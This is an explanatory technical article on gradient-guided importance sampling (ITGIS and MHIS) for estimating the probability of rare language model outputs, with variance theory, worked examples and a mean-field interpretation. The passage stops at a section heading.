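# Gradient-guided importance sampling over input tokens for estimating rare language model outputs

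## The estimation problem and why naive sampling fails

Gradient-guided importance sampling estimates how often a language model gives a particular output when that output is too rare to show up in random testing. Running a model on random inputs and counting the results reveals a good deal about an output that occurs once in a hundred inputs, but almost nothing about one that occurs once in ten million. Importance sampling, a technique from statistics, draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output, then corrects each result for the change in distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced two methods that choose which inputs to favour using gradients, the derivatives of a model's score with respect to its input: Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling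 (MHIS). The work was done at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mostly theoretical research on AI alignment.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives two reasons for estimating such small probabilities. First, a model may receive far more inputs in deployment than in testing. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with a billion users running AI agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Second, the inputs may change after release, by accident or because someone is searching for ones that cause failures, and a failure that was very rare in testing may become common.

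### The task

The general problem is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when the input is drawn from a formally specified distribution. ARC's motivating example of such a property is a "catastrophe detector" that judges whether an action proposed by the model would cause large-scale harm.

Wu and Hilton study a much narrower case. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a finite vocabulary (48,262 of them in the models they used). An input x is a sequence of k tokens, with k the same for every input, and the input distribution p treats each position separately:

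p(x) = p_1(x_1) · p_2(x_2) · … · p_k(x_k)

The token at one position therefore gives no information about its neighbours. Samples from such a distribution over English words are incoherent, and ARC calls the independence assumption "a pretty restrictive choice". However, the assumption makes it easy to compute p(x) exactly, as a product of k known probabilities, and ITGIS requires it.

The model is a transformer, the standard neural network design for language. For each token i in the vocabulary it computes a logit M_i(x), a raw score for how well that token would continue the input. Chatbots usually convert logits into probabilities and draw the next token at random. Here the model always outputs the token with the largest logit, a rule known as argmax, so the same input gives the same output every time. Fix one target token t, whose score M_t(x) is the target logit. The failure region is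 the set of inputs on which t wins:

M_t(x) > M_i(x) for every other token i

The task is to estimate the probability that an input drawn from p lands in that region. Since p already names the distribution, write μ for this probability:

μ = Pr_{x~p}[M(x) = t]

All the randomness in μ comes from the input. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) remarked that little depends on the model being deterministic, because any random bits it uses can be treated as an extra part of the input. μ still differs from what Yang and colleagues estimate, which is how often a single fixed prompt leads to a bad output when the model samples its words at random.

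The target tokens in this setting are arbitrary (Hilton's example is "tree"), so producing one is a "failure" in name only. Wu and Hilton concede that the set-up is unrealistic, since a developer who feared one particular token could filter it out, and the behaviours that worry people involve long stretches of generated text or actions in the outside world. They respond that formal properties can cover more than they seem to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can be made formal by having a second model read the code and say whether it contains bugs, and checking whether its answer ends in yes. This works as a definition, but it is less useful for the two gradient methods, which need a score that varies smoothly with the input. It is not obvious that a verdict on a page of generated code varies smoothly in the way a single logit does.

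The value of μ also depends on the input distribution p. A listener at Hilton's talk asked why a probability under an ordinary distribution should be any guide to an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to think of plausible situations first. The hope is to randomise enough details that the triggering inputs fall inside the distribution, even if only with a tiny probability. He was not sure this was a very good answer, and it still leaves the usefulness of μ heavily dependent on the choice of p.

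### Scoring every token with one gradient

Derivatives require quantities that vary continuously, but tokens are discrete, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". The one-hot representation addresses this by writing each token as a row of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 everywhere else. An input of k tokens becomes a table with k rows and one column for each token in the vocabulary.

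A transformer begins by multiplying each row by a matrix that holds one vector per token. With a one-hot row the multiplication just looks up the right vector, but the arithmetic works equally well for a row of fractions. The target logit is thus a function of every number in the table, and a single backward pass (the computation that developers also use to train networks) yields its derivative with respect to all of them. Call the derivative for position i and token v g(i, v). The effect of putting v at position i in place of the present token x_i is then roughly

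M_t(x with v at position i) − M_t(x) ≈ g(i, v) − g(i, x_i)

Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "tree", position 4 holds "cat", and the gradient row for position 4 is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. Changing "cat" to "dog" should raise the target logit by about 1.3, and changing it to "tree" should lower it by about 0.5. Both estimates subtract the entry for "cat", 0.2. This term is the same for every candidate, so the row alone is enough to rank the whole vocabulary at that position.

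For an input of 33 tokens and a vocabulary of 48,262, one forward and one backward pass produce about 1.6 million scores, whereas testing every substitution directly would take a forward pass for each. The scores are approximate because a gradient describes very small changes, while a substitution moves one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. They are reliable only where the logit responds to the table in a nearly linear way. They also measure only the effect on the target logit, so a token that raises the target by 2 and its strongest rival by 3 scores well even though it moves the input further from the failure region.

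### Counting hits

The obvious estimator ignores all this. Naive sampling draws n inputs from p, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction on which the target token came out. Each draw is a biased coin flip that scores 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n:

standard deviation of the estimate = √( μ(1 − μ) / n )

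For a tiny μ this number is tiny too, which says little about quality. An error of 0.00001 is excellent if the truth is 0.3 and useless if the truth is 0.0000001. The textbook remedy, as in the lecture notes *Methods of Monte Carlo Simulation*, is to divide by the true probability. The result is the relative error:

relative error = √( (1 − μ) / (nμ) ) ≈ 1/√(nμ)

The expected number of hits is nμ, so the relative error is 1/√(nμ). A relative error of ε therefore takes about 1/(ε²μ) draws, and an output ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

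If μ = 10⁻⁷ and we draw 65,536 samples (2¹⁶, the computing budget that Wu and Hilton allow each method), the expected number of hits is 0.0066. About 99.3% of such experiments find no hits and return an estimate of 0. Nearly all the others find one hit and return 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high. No run can return an estimate close to the truth, because every estimate is a whole number of hits divided by the number of draws. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected hits, or 10⁹ draws, which is some 15,000 times the budget. Even this is a modest standard, since the 10% is only one standard deviation. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for a sample size sufficient to keep the estimate within a chosen relative error at a chosen confidence level. For 10% error and 95% confidence, the formula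 gives 2 × 10¹⁰ draws.

The same arithmetic covers the range from which Wu and Hilton took their target tokens, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵:

| True probability μ | Expected hits in 65,536 draws | Chance of at least one hit | Relative error | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 48% | 1.2 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 0.65% | 12 | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 0.0066% | 120 | 10¹¹ |

Wu and Hilton chose the budget so that naive sampling would "almost never" give a positive estimate. This is accurate for most of the range, but at the upper end, 10⁻⁵, nearly half of all runs would give one. To get reference values for testing their methods, they used naive sampling with 2³² draws, about 4.3 billion. By the formula above, that many draws estimate a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 5%, but one of 10⁻⁹ only to within about 48%.

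*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats a zero estimate as a substantial error because it misses the true value by 100% of that value. The standard error computed from 65,536 zeros is also 0, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The tester wants to distinguish a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, but both give the same result. Zero hits still support an upper bound. If μ were above 3/n, a run without any hits would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 65,536 misses allow the tester to say with 95% confidence that μ is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Over a billion inputs, that bound would still allow some 46,000 failures.

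### The importance sampling identity

Importance sampling takes its inputs from a second distribution q over the same sequences, called the proposal. The name can mislead, because nothing about q is tentative: it is simply the distribution from which the tester draws. Write 1[M(x) = t] for a quantity that equals 1 when the model outputs the target token and 0 when it does not. Then

Pr_{x~p}[M(x) = t] = E_{x~q}[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t] ]

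where E_{x~q} means the average over draws from q. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. It shrinks the contribution of inputs that q produces too often and enlarges that of inputs it produces too seldom. The proof takes two lines, with the sums running over all x that q can produce:

E_{x~q}[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t] ] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]

= Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t] = μ

The tester draws n inputs from q and averages the weighted results. Each weighted result has expectation μ, so the average also has expectation μ for any n, which means the estimator is unbiased. Being unbiased doesn't guarantee that an estimate from a single run is accurate. Naive sampling is also unbiased, and it returned 0 in more than 99% of runs in the example above.

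The last step of the proof requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x) is positive and the model outputs the target token. Otherwise, the second sum omits inputs that contribute to μ. Yang and colleagues state this requirement for token sequences, and Bai and colleagues state its counterpart for continuous inputs. Where the model outputs some other token, q may be zero because those terms vanish anyway. If q is zero on part of the failure region, the average converges to μ minus the probability of the missing part. The estimate is then too low, and drawing more samples from q will not reveal the error. ITGIS, which tilts each position separately by averaged gradients, and MHIS, which walks through whole sequences toward a high target logit, both build q by multiplying p by an exponential. An exponential is never zero, so both proposals meet the condition in theory, although a limited number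 of draws may still miss part of the failure region.

The weight also has to be computable, which requires exact input probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) lists this requirement as a drawback of these methods. It is one reason why distributions with independent positions are convenient.

A two-token example shows how much importance sampling can help. Suppose the token "x" appears at each position independently with probability 0.001, and the model outputs the target only on "x x", so μ = 10⁻⁶. If q instead puts "x" at each position with probability 0.5, one draw in four is a hit on average. Each hit has weight 10⁻⁶/0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate's expected value is still 10⁻⁶. A hundred draws from q give a relative error of 17%, and naive sampling would need about 33 million draws to match that.

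The toy example is easy because q was chosen with the failure region already known. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. With a finite vocabulary and a fixed input length, the variance is finite as long as q meets the support condition, but it can still be far higher than that of naive sampling. For example, a q that put "x" at each position with probability 0.0001 would satisfy the identity, but it would produce a hit only once in a hundred million draws on average, and each hit would carry a weight of 100.

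## What theory says about the variance of a tilted proposal

Every proposal that covers the failure region gives an estimator with expected value μ, so the choice between proposals depends on variance. The variance has a short exact formula, which also gives the best possible proposal.

### The variance formula and the ideal proposal

Write F for the failure region and w(x) = p(x)/q(x) for the importance weight. A single draw from q contributes w(x) if x lies in F and 0 otherwise. The variance of a random quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

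variance of one draw = E_{x~q}[ w(x)² · 1[x in F] ] − μ² = Σ_{x in F} p(x)²/q(x) − μ²

Averaging n independent draws divides this variance by n. Each term in the sum has q(x) in the denominator, so the failing inputs that are common under p and rare under q add the most variance. If tilting reduces such an input's probability to a hundredth of its original value, its term grows a hundredfold. When q = p, the formula reduces to μ − μ², the variance of naive sampling.

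The variance falls to zero for one particular choice of q. Let p_F be p conditioned on failure:

p_F(x) = p(x)/μ for x in F, and 0 elsewhere

If a tester draws inputs from p and discards those on which the model does not output the target token, the remaining inputs follow the distribution p_F. If q = p_F, the weight of every draw is p(x) divided by p(x)/μ, which is μ, the probability being estimated. A single draw therefore gives the exact answer, so statisticians call p_F the zero-variance proposal.

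The ideal proposal p_F, which is p conditioned on failure, can't be used directly because computing its weights requires μ, the quantity being estimated. It is also hard to sample from. Drawing from p and keeping only the failures is as slow as naive sampling. A Markov chain can sample from p_F without knowing its normalising constant μ, but the weights still require μ, and estimating it introduces bias. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where they estimate how often a model's random outputs to a fixed prompt are harmful. Their ideal proposal is the model conditioned on giving a harmful output, which they call "generally intractable" to sample. In practice, p_F is a target to approximate.

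### Variance as a distance from the ideal

Dividing the variance by μ² gives the relative variance, which can be written entirely in terms of p_F and q:

relative variance of one draw = Σ_{x in F} p_F(x)²/q(x) − 1 = χ²(p_F‖q)

The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between p_F and q, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is 0 only when they coincide. The relative error of an estimate from n draws is therefore √(χ²(p_F‖q)/n). Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Beyond exponential tilting* to compare several proposals for rare events. For naive sampling, the divergence is 1/μ − 1.

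It helps to split this divergence into two factors. Let Q be the probability that a draw from q is a hit, and let q_F be q conditioned on failure. Inside F, q(x) = Q · q_F(x), so

1 + χ²(p_F‖q) = (1/Q) · (1 + χ²(p_F‖q_F))

The factor 1/Q accounts for the variance due to misses, and the other factor accounts for the variance due to uneven weights among the hits. Naive sampling gives every hit the same weight, so all of its variance comes from misses. A strongly tilted proposal can produce hits on nearly every draw, but with weights that differ by many orders of magnitude. A tester who looks only at the hit rate will not notice this problem. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove that an estimate's relative error can converge to zero only if the expected number of hits grows without limit, and that this condition is not sufficient.

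### How many draws are enough

Variance can overstate the difficulty of a problem. It squares the weights, so a huge weight that almost never occurs can dominate it even when nearly every run gives a good estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, instead asked how many draws make the estimate close to μ, in ratio, with high probability. Their answer depends on a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

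L = KL(p_F‖q) = Σ_{x in F} p_F(x) · ln( p_F(x)/q(x) )

A tester needs about exp(L) draws, by the following rough argument. Let ρ(x) = p_F(x)/q(x), so that L is the average of ln ρ(x) over inputs drawn from p_F. If ln ρ(x) is usually close to L, then the inputs that make up most of μ are about exp(L) times rarer under q than under p_F, so it takes about exp(L) draws from q to see one.

The theorem itself has an upper and a lower half, which hold for any t ≥ 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, with x drawn from p_F:

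- With n = exp(L + t) draws, the average of |estimate/μ − 1| is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr[ln ρ(x) > L + t/2].
- With n = exp(L − t) draws, the probability that the estimate reaches (1 − δ)μ is at most e^(−t/2) + Pr[ln ρ(x) ≤ L − t/2]/(1 − δ).

In practice, the lower half means that an estimate from too few draws usually comes out too low. Li and colleagues explain that this is because the inputs carrying most of the probability have not yet been drawn. For someone testing a model for dangerous behaviour, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it makes the model look safer than it is.

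The theorem assumes that the draws from q are independent and that q is positive throughout F. It is useful only if ln ρ(x) also stays close to its average, L. If ln ρ(x) typically differs from L by s, the theorem determines the required sample size only to within a factor of about e^s in either direction, which is about 150 for s = 5. In the simplest case, naive sampling, ρ(x) equals 1/μ for every failing input, so ln ρ(x) does not vary and the threshold is 1/μ draws.

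Later work tightened the result. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived necessary sample sizes in terms of the KL and chi-squared divergences, without assuming that the number of draws tends to infinity. Beh and colleagues found an exact condition that does not require concentration. For a sequence of problems that may get harder as n grows, the ratio of the estimate to μ converges to 1 if and only if ρ(x)/n converges to 0 for x drawn from p_F.

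The two divergences are related by exp(L) ≤ 1 + χ²(p_F‖q), and the gap has no upper limit. Beh and colleagues study a normally distributed input that fails when it passes a distant cutoff in one direction. Among normal proposals, the one with the smallest KL divergence has a threshold exp(L) that approaches about 1.5 draws as the failure becomes rarer, but the variance of its estimate is infinite. They conjecture that once n is large enough for naive sampling to work too, naive sampling may converge faster than this proposal. The variance can't be infinite for token sequences of fixed length, but a proposal can still have a small exp(L) and a large variance.

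Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their theory is "possibly not very useful from a practical point of view", because computing L requires knowing p_F. But the theory does give a criterion for choosing between proposals. Angell and colleagues, for example, build a family of deliberately unsafe versions of a model and pick the one with the smallest estimated KL divergence from the ideal proposal.

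### The Boltzmann tilt

ITGIS and MHIS do not search for the smallest divergence from p_F. They take a score s(x) that is supposed to be high where the target token is likely, and multiply p by an exponential of it:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ_x p(x) · exp(s(x)/T)

This form comes from statistical physics, where it is called a Boltzmann distribution and T is the temperature. When T is very high, q is almost the same as p. As T approaches 0, q concentrates on the inputs with the highest scores.

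Wu and Hilton note that this q maximises

E_{x~q}[s(x)] − T · KL(q‖p)

The proof is a rearrangement. For any distribution r over inputs, substituting the definition of q gives

E_{x~r}[s(x)] − T · KL(r‖p) = T · ln Z − T · KL(r‖q)

Only the last term depends on r. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when r = q, so q is the unique maximiser. The temperature T is the penalty on the expected score for each unit of divergence from p, so a higher T keeps q closer to p.

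The tilt's objective differs from minimizing variance. It penalizes KL(q‖p), the departure from the original distribution, whereas the required sample size depends on KL(p_F‖q), the distance from the ideal. The objective also does not include the failure region F. An input on which the target token barely has the highest logit counts toward μ in the same way as one on which it leads by a wide margin, but the tilt makes the second kind exponentially more likely relative to p. A score equal to 1 on F and 0 elsewhere would fix this, since lowering T would then bring q as close to p_F as desired, but such a score is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient. The target logit has a useful gradient, but using it makes q favour higher logits even among inputs on which the target token already ranks first.

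Li and colleagues quantify this for the classical exponential tilt, which moves the centre of a normal distribution to the most probable failing point. As the noise strength ε shrinks and failure becomes rarer, the relative error per draw grows like ε^(−1/4), because most of the failure probability lies in a thin layer just inside the boundary and the tilted distribution spreads its draws far more widely. The tilt is still far better than naive sampling, which needs a number of draws that grows exponentially in 1/ε. They also construct a proposal shaped to fit the boundary and prove that, apart from some truncation of extreme values, its relative error shrinks to zero.

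### Twenty positions, worked through

Consider an input with 20 positions. At each one a "helpful" token appears independently with probability 0.1, and the model outputs the target token when at least 12 positions hold helpful tokens. The number of helpful tokens has a binomial distribution, so

μ = Σ_{k=12}^{20} C(20,k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(20−k) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 20. Inputs with exactly 12 helpful tokens account for 93% of this probability.

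Let the score be the number of helpful tokens. The Boltzmann tilt then keeps the positions independent and multiplies the odds of a helpful token at each position by exp(1/T). A temperature of 0.38 multiplies the odds by 13.5, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6. The expected number of helpful tokens is then 12, at the edge of the failure region. Chatterjee and Diaconis show for a similar problem with fair coins that the edge is asymptotically the best place for the mean.

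An input with k helpful tokens has weight

w = (0.1/0.6)^k · (0.9/0.4)^(20−k)

This is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 12, and each further helpful token divides it by 13.5. To get the second moment, square the weight and average over hits:

E_{x~q}[w² · 1[x in F]] = Σ_{k=12}^{20} C(20,k) · (0.1²/0.6)^k · (0.9²/0.4)^(20−k) ≈ 1.64 × 10⁻¹⁴

Dividing the second moment by μ² = 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁵ gives 4.86, and subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of about 3.9 per draw. With 65,536 draws, the relative error is √(3.9/65,536), or about 0.8%, compared with about 1,600% for naive sampling with the same number of draws.

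About 60% of the draws are hits, so misses account for a factor of only 1.7 in the 4.86. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from uneven weights. The 18% of draws with exactly 12 helpful tokens supply 93% of the estimate.

The result depends heavily on the temperature:

| Probability of a helpful token under q | Temperature | Draws that are hits | Relative variance per draw | exp(L) | Relative error with 65,536 draws |
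|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (naive sampling) | infinite | 0.0000058% | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1,600% |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.5% | 230 | 220 | 5.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 60% | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 99.99% | 2,400 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | almost 100% | 7.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 109,000% |

A tilt to 0.3 gives a usable estimate even though only one draw in 200 is a hit. With a tilt to 0.99 almost every draw is a hit, but the tilt is thousands of times worse than naive sampling. Nearly all its draws have 18 or more helpful tokens, and inputs with exactly 12 come up about once in 90 billion draws. A typical run of 65,536 draws would include no input with fewer than 16 helpful tokens, and its estimate would be near 3 × 10⁻¹³, more than 100,000 times too low. The lower half of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem describes this underestimation.

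The upper half is much looser here. For the tilt to 0.6 and 65,536 draws, it guarantees an average relative error below 9%, while the variance formula gives 0.8%. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

### The cost of length

When the positions are independent under both p and q, the importance weight is a product with one factor for each position, and so is its second moment:

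E_{x~q}[w(x)²] = Π_i E_{x_i~q_i}[ (p_i(x_i)/q_i(x_i))² ]

Each factor is at least 1, and equals 1 only where the distribution under q is unchanged at that position, so modest tilts compound. Raising one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.31, and scaling down the others to make room, gives a factor of about 1.2. If every position is tilted this much, the product is 1.2³³, or about 410, over 33 positions, the length of some of Wu and Hilton's inputs, and about 80 million over 100 positions.

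These figures describe the weights of all inputs, but only the weights of hits enter the variance of the estimate. In the 20-position example with the tilt to 0.6, the second moment of the weights is 2.04 per position and about 1.6 million in total. Most of that total comes from inputs with few helpful tokens, which have very large weights but are misses and add nothing to the estimate. Dividing the total by μ² gives an upper bound of 4.7 × 10²⁰ on the same ratio for hits alone, which is 4.86. Beh and colleagues describe this kind of bound as extremely rough when the probability is small.

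The full product applies to positions that q tilts but that don't affect the output. Whether x is a hit does not depend on them, so restricting to hits does not remove their factors. Suppose the 20-position input gains 33 irrelevant positions, each tilted enough to contribute a factor of 1.2. The second moment rises from 4.86μ² to about 2,000μ², and the relative error with 65,536 draws rises from 0.8% to 17%. An imperfect score therefore requires many more draws on long inputs, even if its mistakes at each position are small.

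The KL divergence also adds up over independent positions, so exp(L) grows exponentially with length too, though more slowly. Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the two growth rates using coin flips. For 100 flips, with a heads probability of 0.7 under the target and 0.5 under the proposal, their formulas give about 3,700 draws by the KL criterion and 2.8 million by the variance criterion.

### Effective sample size

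A tester does not know χ²(p_F‖q) or L and has to judge the proposal from the weights that came up. The usual summary is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

If all n weights are equal, n_eff = n. If one weight dwarfs the rest, n_eff is close to 1.

For estimating μ, the sums in n_eff should include only the hits. As n grows, n_eff then approaches n/(1 + χ²(p_F‖q)), which ties it directly to the relative variance. With the tilt to 0.6, 65,536 draws give an effective sample of about 13,500 hits, and naive sampling would need about 230 billion draws to find that many. If the sums also included misses, the huge weights of inputs with few helpful tokens would make n_eff misleadingly low, and a tester might discard a good estimate.

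With the tilt to 0.99, the effective sample size (n_eff) is low enough to show that the estimate is unreliable. The estimate typically rests on about three draws with 16 helpful tokens, so n_eff is about 3 out of 65,536 hits. But n_eff depends only on the weights of inputs that the run has found. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a proposal that is uniform over N inputs and a target distribution that puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Until that input is drawn, every weight is exactly 1/2, so n_eff equals n, its maximum, even though the estimate of the total probability is 1/2 instead of 1. In the same way, n_eff can be misleadingly high when q rarely reaches a separate part of the failure region.

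The variance computed from a run's own draws is also an unreliable check on accuracy. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the computed variance is very likely to be below the tolerance. Some problems need far more draws than that, so a small computed variance does not show that the estimate is accurate. In the coin-flip example with 100 flips, the computed standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, including at sample sizes where the actual error was large. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead using the average share of the total weight held by the largest weight. This measure detected the problem in the coin-flip example, but it also misses the hidden input in the uniform example.

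## Tilting each token position by its averaged gradient

The 20-position example came with a list of helpful tokens. A real model has no such list, so ITGIS works one out from gradients. It gives every token at every position a score and applies a Boltzmann tilt to each position separately:

q_i(v) = p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T) / Z_i

where Z_i makes the probabilities at position i sum to 1. The score is the token's average gradient over inputs drawn from the proposal:

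s_i(v) = E_{x~q}[ g(i, v) ]

Here g(i, v) is the one-hot gradient from the first section. The positions stay independent, so the tester can sample each one separately and compute q(x) exactly as a product. A token with probability 0 under p also has probability 0 under q, so any fixed text in the input stays fixed.

This definition is circular because the scores are averages over q, and q depends on the scores. Wu and Hilton therefore refine the two alternately.

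### The algorithm

All scores start at zero, which makes the first proposal equal to p. The method then repeats the following steps for 256 rounds:

1. Compute q from the current scores, as a list of 48,262 probabilities for each position.
2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from q.
3. Run the model forward and backward on each input and average the gradients of the target logit over the batch. This gives a fresh score ŝ_i(v) for every token at every position.
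4. Combine the fresh scores with those of earlier rounds in a moving average that favours recent ones. This average becomes the new score.
5. Average the weighted hits, (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t], over the same 256 inputs, using the q that produced them.

The final estimate is the plain average of the 256 batch estimates. The moving average in step 4, after round j, is

s^(j) = (ŝ^(j) + α·ŝ^(j−1) + … + α^(j−1)·ŝ^(1)) / (1 + α + … + α^(j−1))

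with α = 0.9. After many rounds, the newest batch has a weight of 10% and the last seven batches together have just over half. If the noise in different batches is independent, this average is about as steady as a plain average over 19 batches, or some 4,900 inputs. The denominator also matters at the start. After the first round the score equals ŝ^(1), not a tenth of it, so the second batch already gets a tilt of full strength.

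The 256 batches of 256 inputs use the full budget of 65,536 model calls, which excludes backward passes. Each target token needs its own run because the gradients are of that token's logit.

### One position, worked through

Suppose one position can hold three tokens, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 under p, and the averaged gradients give them scores of 0, 1 and 3. At T = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.1. The products are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201, and dividing them by their sum, 1.346, gives q ≈ (0.67, 0.18, 0.15). The rarest token is about 15 times as likely under q as under p. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change q, since the normalisation would cancel it.

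| Temperature | q for the three tokens | Factor p/q for the three tokens | Second moment of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.02 | 1.03, 0.84, 0.56 | 1.007 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.18, 0.15 | 1.35, 0.49, 0.067 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.16, 0.12, 0.72 | 5.6, 0.76, 0.014 | 5.1 |

At T = 5 the proposal barely differs from p. At T = 0.5 it draws the rarest token nearly three-quarters of the time, and the importance weight of any input with the common token grows by a factor of 5.6. The last column gives the factor by which the tilt increases the variance if the position is irrelevant to the output and its scores are only noise. Over 33 such positions, the combined factor is about 1.2 at T = 5, about 1,900 at T = 1 and more than 10²³ at T = 0.5.

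### Why adapting the proposal causes no bias

ITGIS changes its proposal q 255 times during a run, each time based on earlier batches, but its estimate is still unbiased. The earlier batches have already fixed q when a round starts. Given those batches, the new one is an ordinary importance sample from a known distribution, so its estimate has expectation μ by the identity from the first section. This holds whatever the earlier batches contained, so every batch estimate has expectation μ, and so does their average.

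The argument holds only if a batch's gradients affect just the proposals for later batches. The tester must also fix the temperature and the number of rounds beforehand, because stopping the run as soon as a hit appeared would bias the average.

In *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, Owen and Zhou (2019) prove this for adaptive samplers in general. They add that the batch estimates are uncorrelated, even though each proposal depends on earlier draws. The variance of a plain average over K batches is therefore the sum of the batch variances divided by K². Parulekar and Liu describe ITGIS and MHIS as unbiased in principle but note that in practice both often return zero for the rarest outputs.

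### What the early batches cost

The first batch is 256 naive samples from p, and it has the same weight in the estimate as any later batch. If the target logit in the 20-position example is the number of helpful tokens, the gradient is 1 for helpful tokens and 0 for the others on every input, so ITGIS reaches its final tilt in the second batch. At T = 0.38, 65,536 draws from that tilt give a relative error of 0.8%. Drawing the first 256 from p instead raises the relative error to about 100%.

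Almost all of this increase comes from the roughly one run in 67,000 in which the first batch contains a hit. A single untilted hit raises the estimate by about 260 times the true probability. In every other run, the first batch contributes nothing and the estimate is only about 0.4% too low, a much smaller loss than the variance implies. The loss grows if ITGIS needs more rounds to find a useful tilt. If 25 of the 256 batches had no hits, a typical estimate would be about 10% too low.

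Owen and Zhou calculate how much equal weighting increases the variance of the combined estimate when the variance of the batches falls gradually. If the variance of batch k is proportional to 1/k, then by their formula, weighting 256 batches equally gives about 3.1 times the lowest possible variance. If it is proportional to 1/√k, the ratio is about 1.3. They recommend weights proportional to √k, which give at most 9/8 of the lowest possible variance for any power law between constant and 1/k.

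In the 20-position example, the drop between the first two batches is more than four-million-fold, far steeper than any of these power laws. Weights proportional to √k would still leave a relative error of about 9%. Discarding the first batch brings the error back to 0.8%, and the estimate remains unbiased because the decision to discard doesn't depend on the data.

Weighting each batch by the inverse of its own sample variance would be a mistake. Owen and Zhou explain that for rare events a batch with a high estimate also tends to have a high sample variance, so this rule gives less weight to high estimates and biases the result downward. A batch without hits has an estimate and a sample variance of 0, so it would get infinite weight.

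### A mean-field reading

ITGIS can also be understood as a form of mean-field variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a complicated distribution by one with independent parts. The derivation below is not in Wu and Hilton's paper, but it starts from their formula for the Boltzmann tilt.

Let r be the tilt that scores a whole input by its target logit:

r(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z

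Among all distributions q, r maximises E_{x~q}[M_t(x)] − T · KL(q‖p). If we allow only distributions with independent token positions, the maximiser is the one that best fits r, in the sense of having the smallest KL(q‖r).

To find it, hold every position fixed except i. Let m_i(v) be the expected target logit when position i holds v and the other positions follow q. For independent positions KL(q‖p) is a sum over positions, so the part of the objective that depends on q_i is

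Σ_v q_i(v) · m_i(v) − T · KL(q_i‖p_i)

This is the same maximisation problem for a single position, and its solution has the same form:

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(m_i(v)/T)

ITGIS uses this formula with s_i(v) in place of m_i(v). The linear approximation connects the two:

M_t(x with v at position i) ≈ M_t(x) + g(i, v) − g(i, x_i)

Averaging both sides over x drawn from q turns the left side into m_i(v) and the middle term on the right into s_i(v). The other two terms on the right do not depend on v, so they cancel when q_i is normalised. A proposal that the ITGIS update leaves unchanged therefore approximately solves the mean-field equations.

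The derivation shows two sources of error. The first is curvature within a row of the one-hot table, which causes errors in the scores. If the target logit were linear in each row with the other rows held fixed, s_i(v) and m_i(v) would differ only by a constant, even if the logit multiplied entries from different rows together. The second is interaction between rows, which can make r unlike any distribution with independent positions.

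The mean-field interpretation does not guarantee that ITGIS finds the best fit. Textbook mean-field algorithms update one position at a time, and no such update can lower the objective. ITGIS updates all positions at once and relies on the moving average to damp oscillations. The objective can also have several solutions, and the one ITGIS reaches depends on where it starts.

### Fitting the proposal to actual failures

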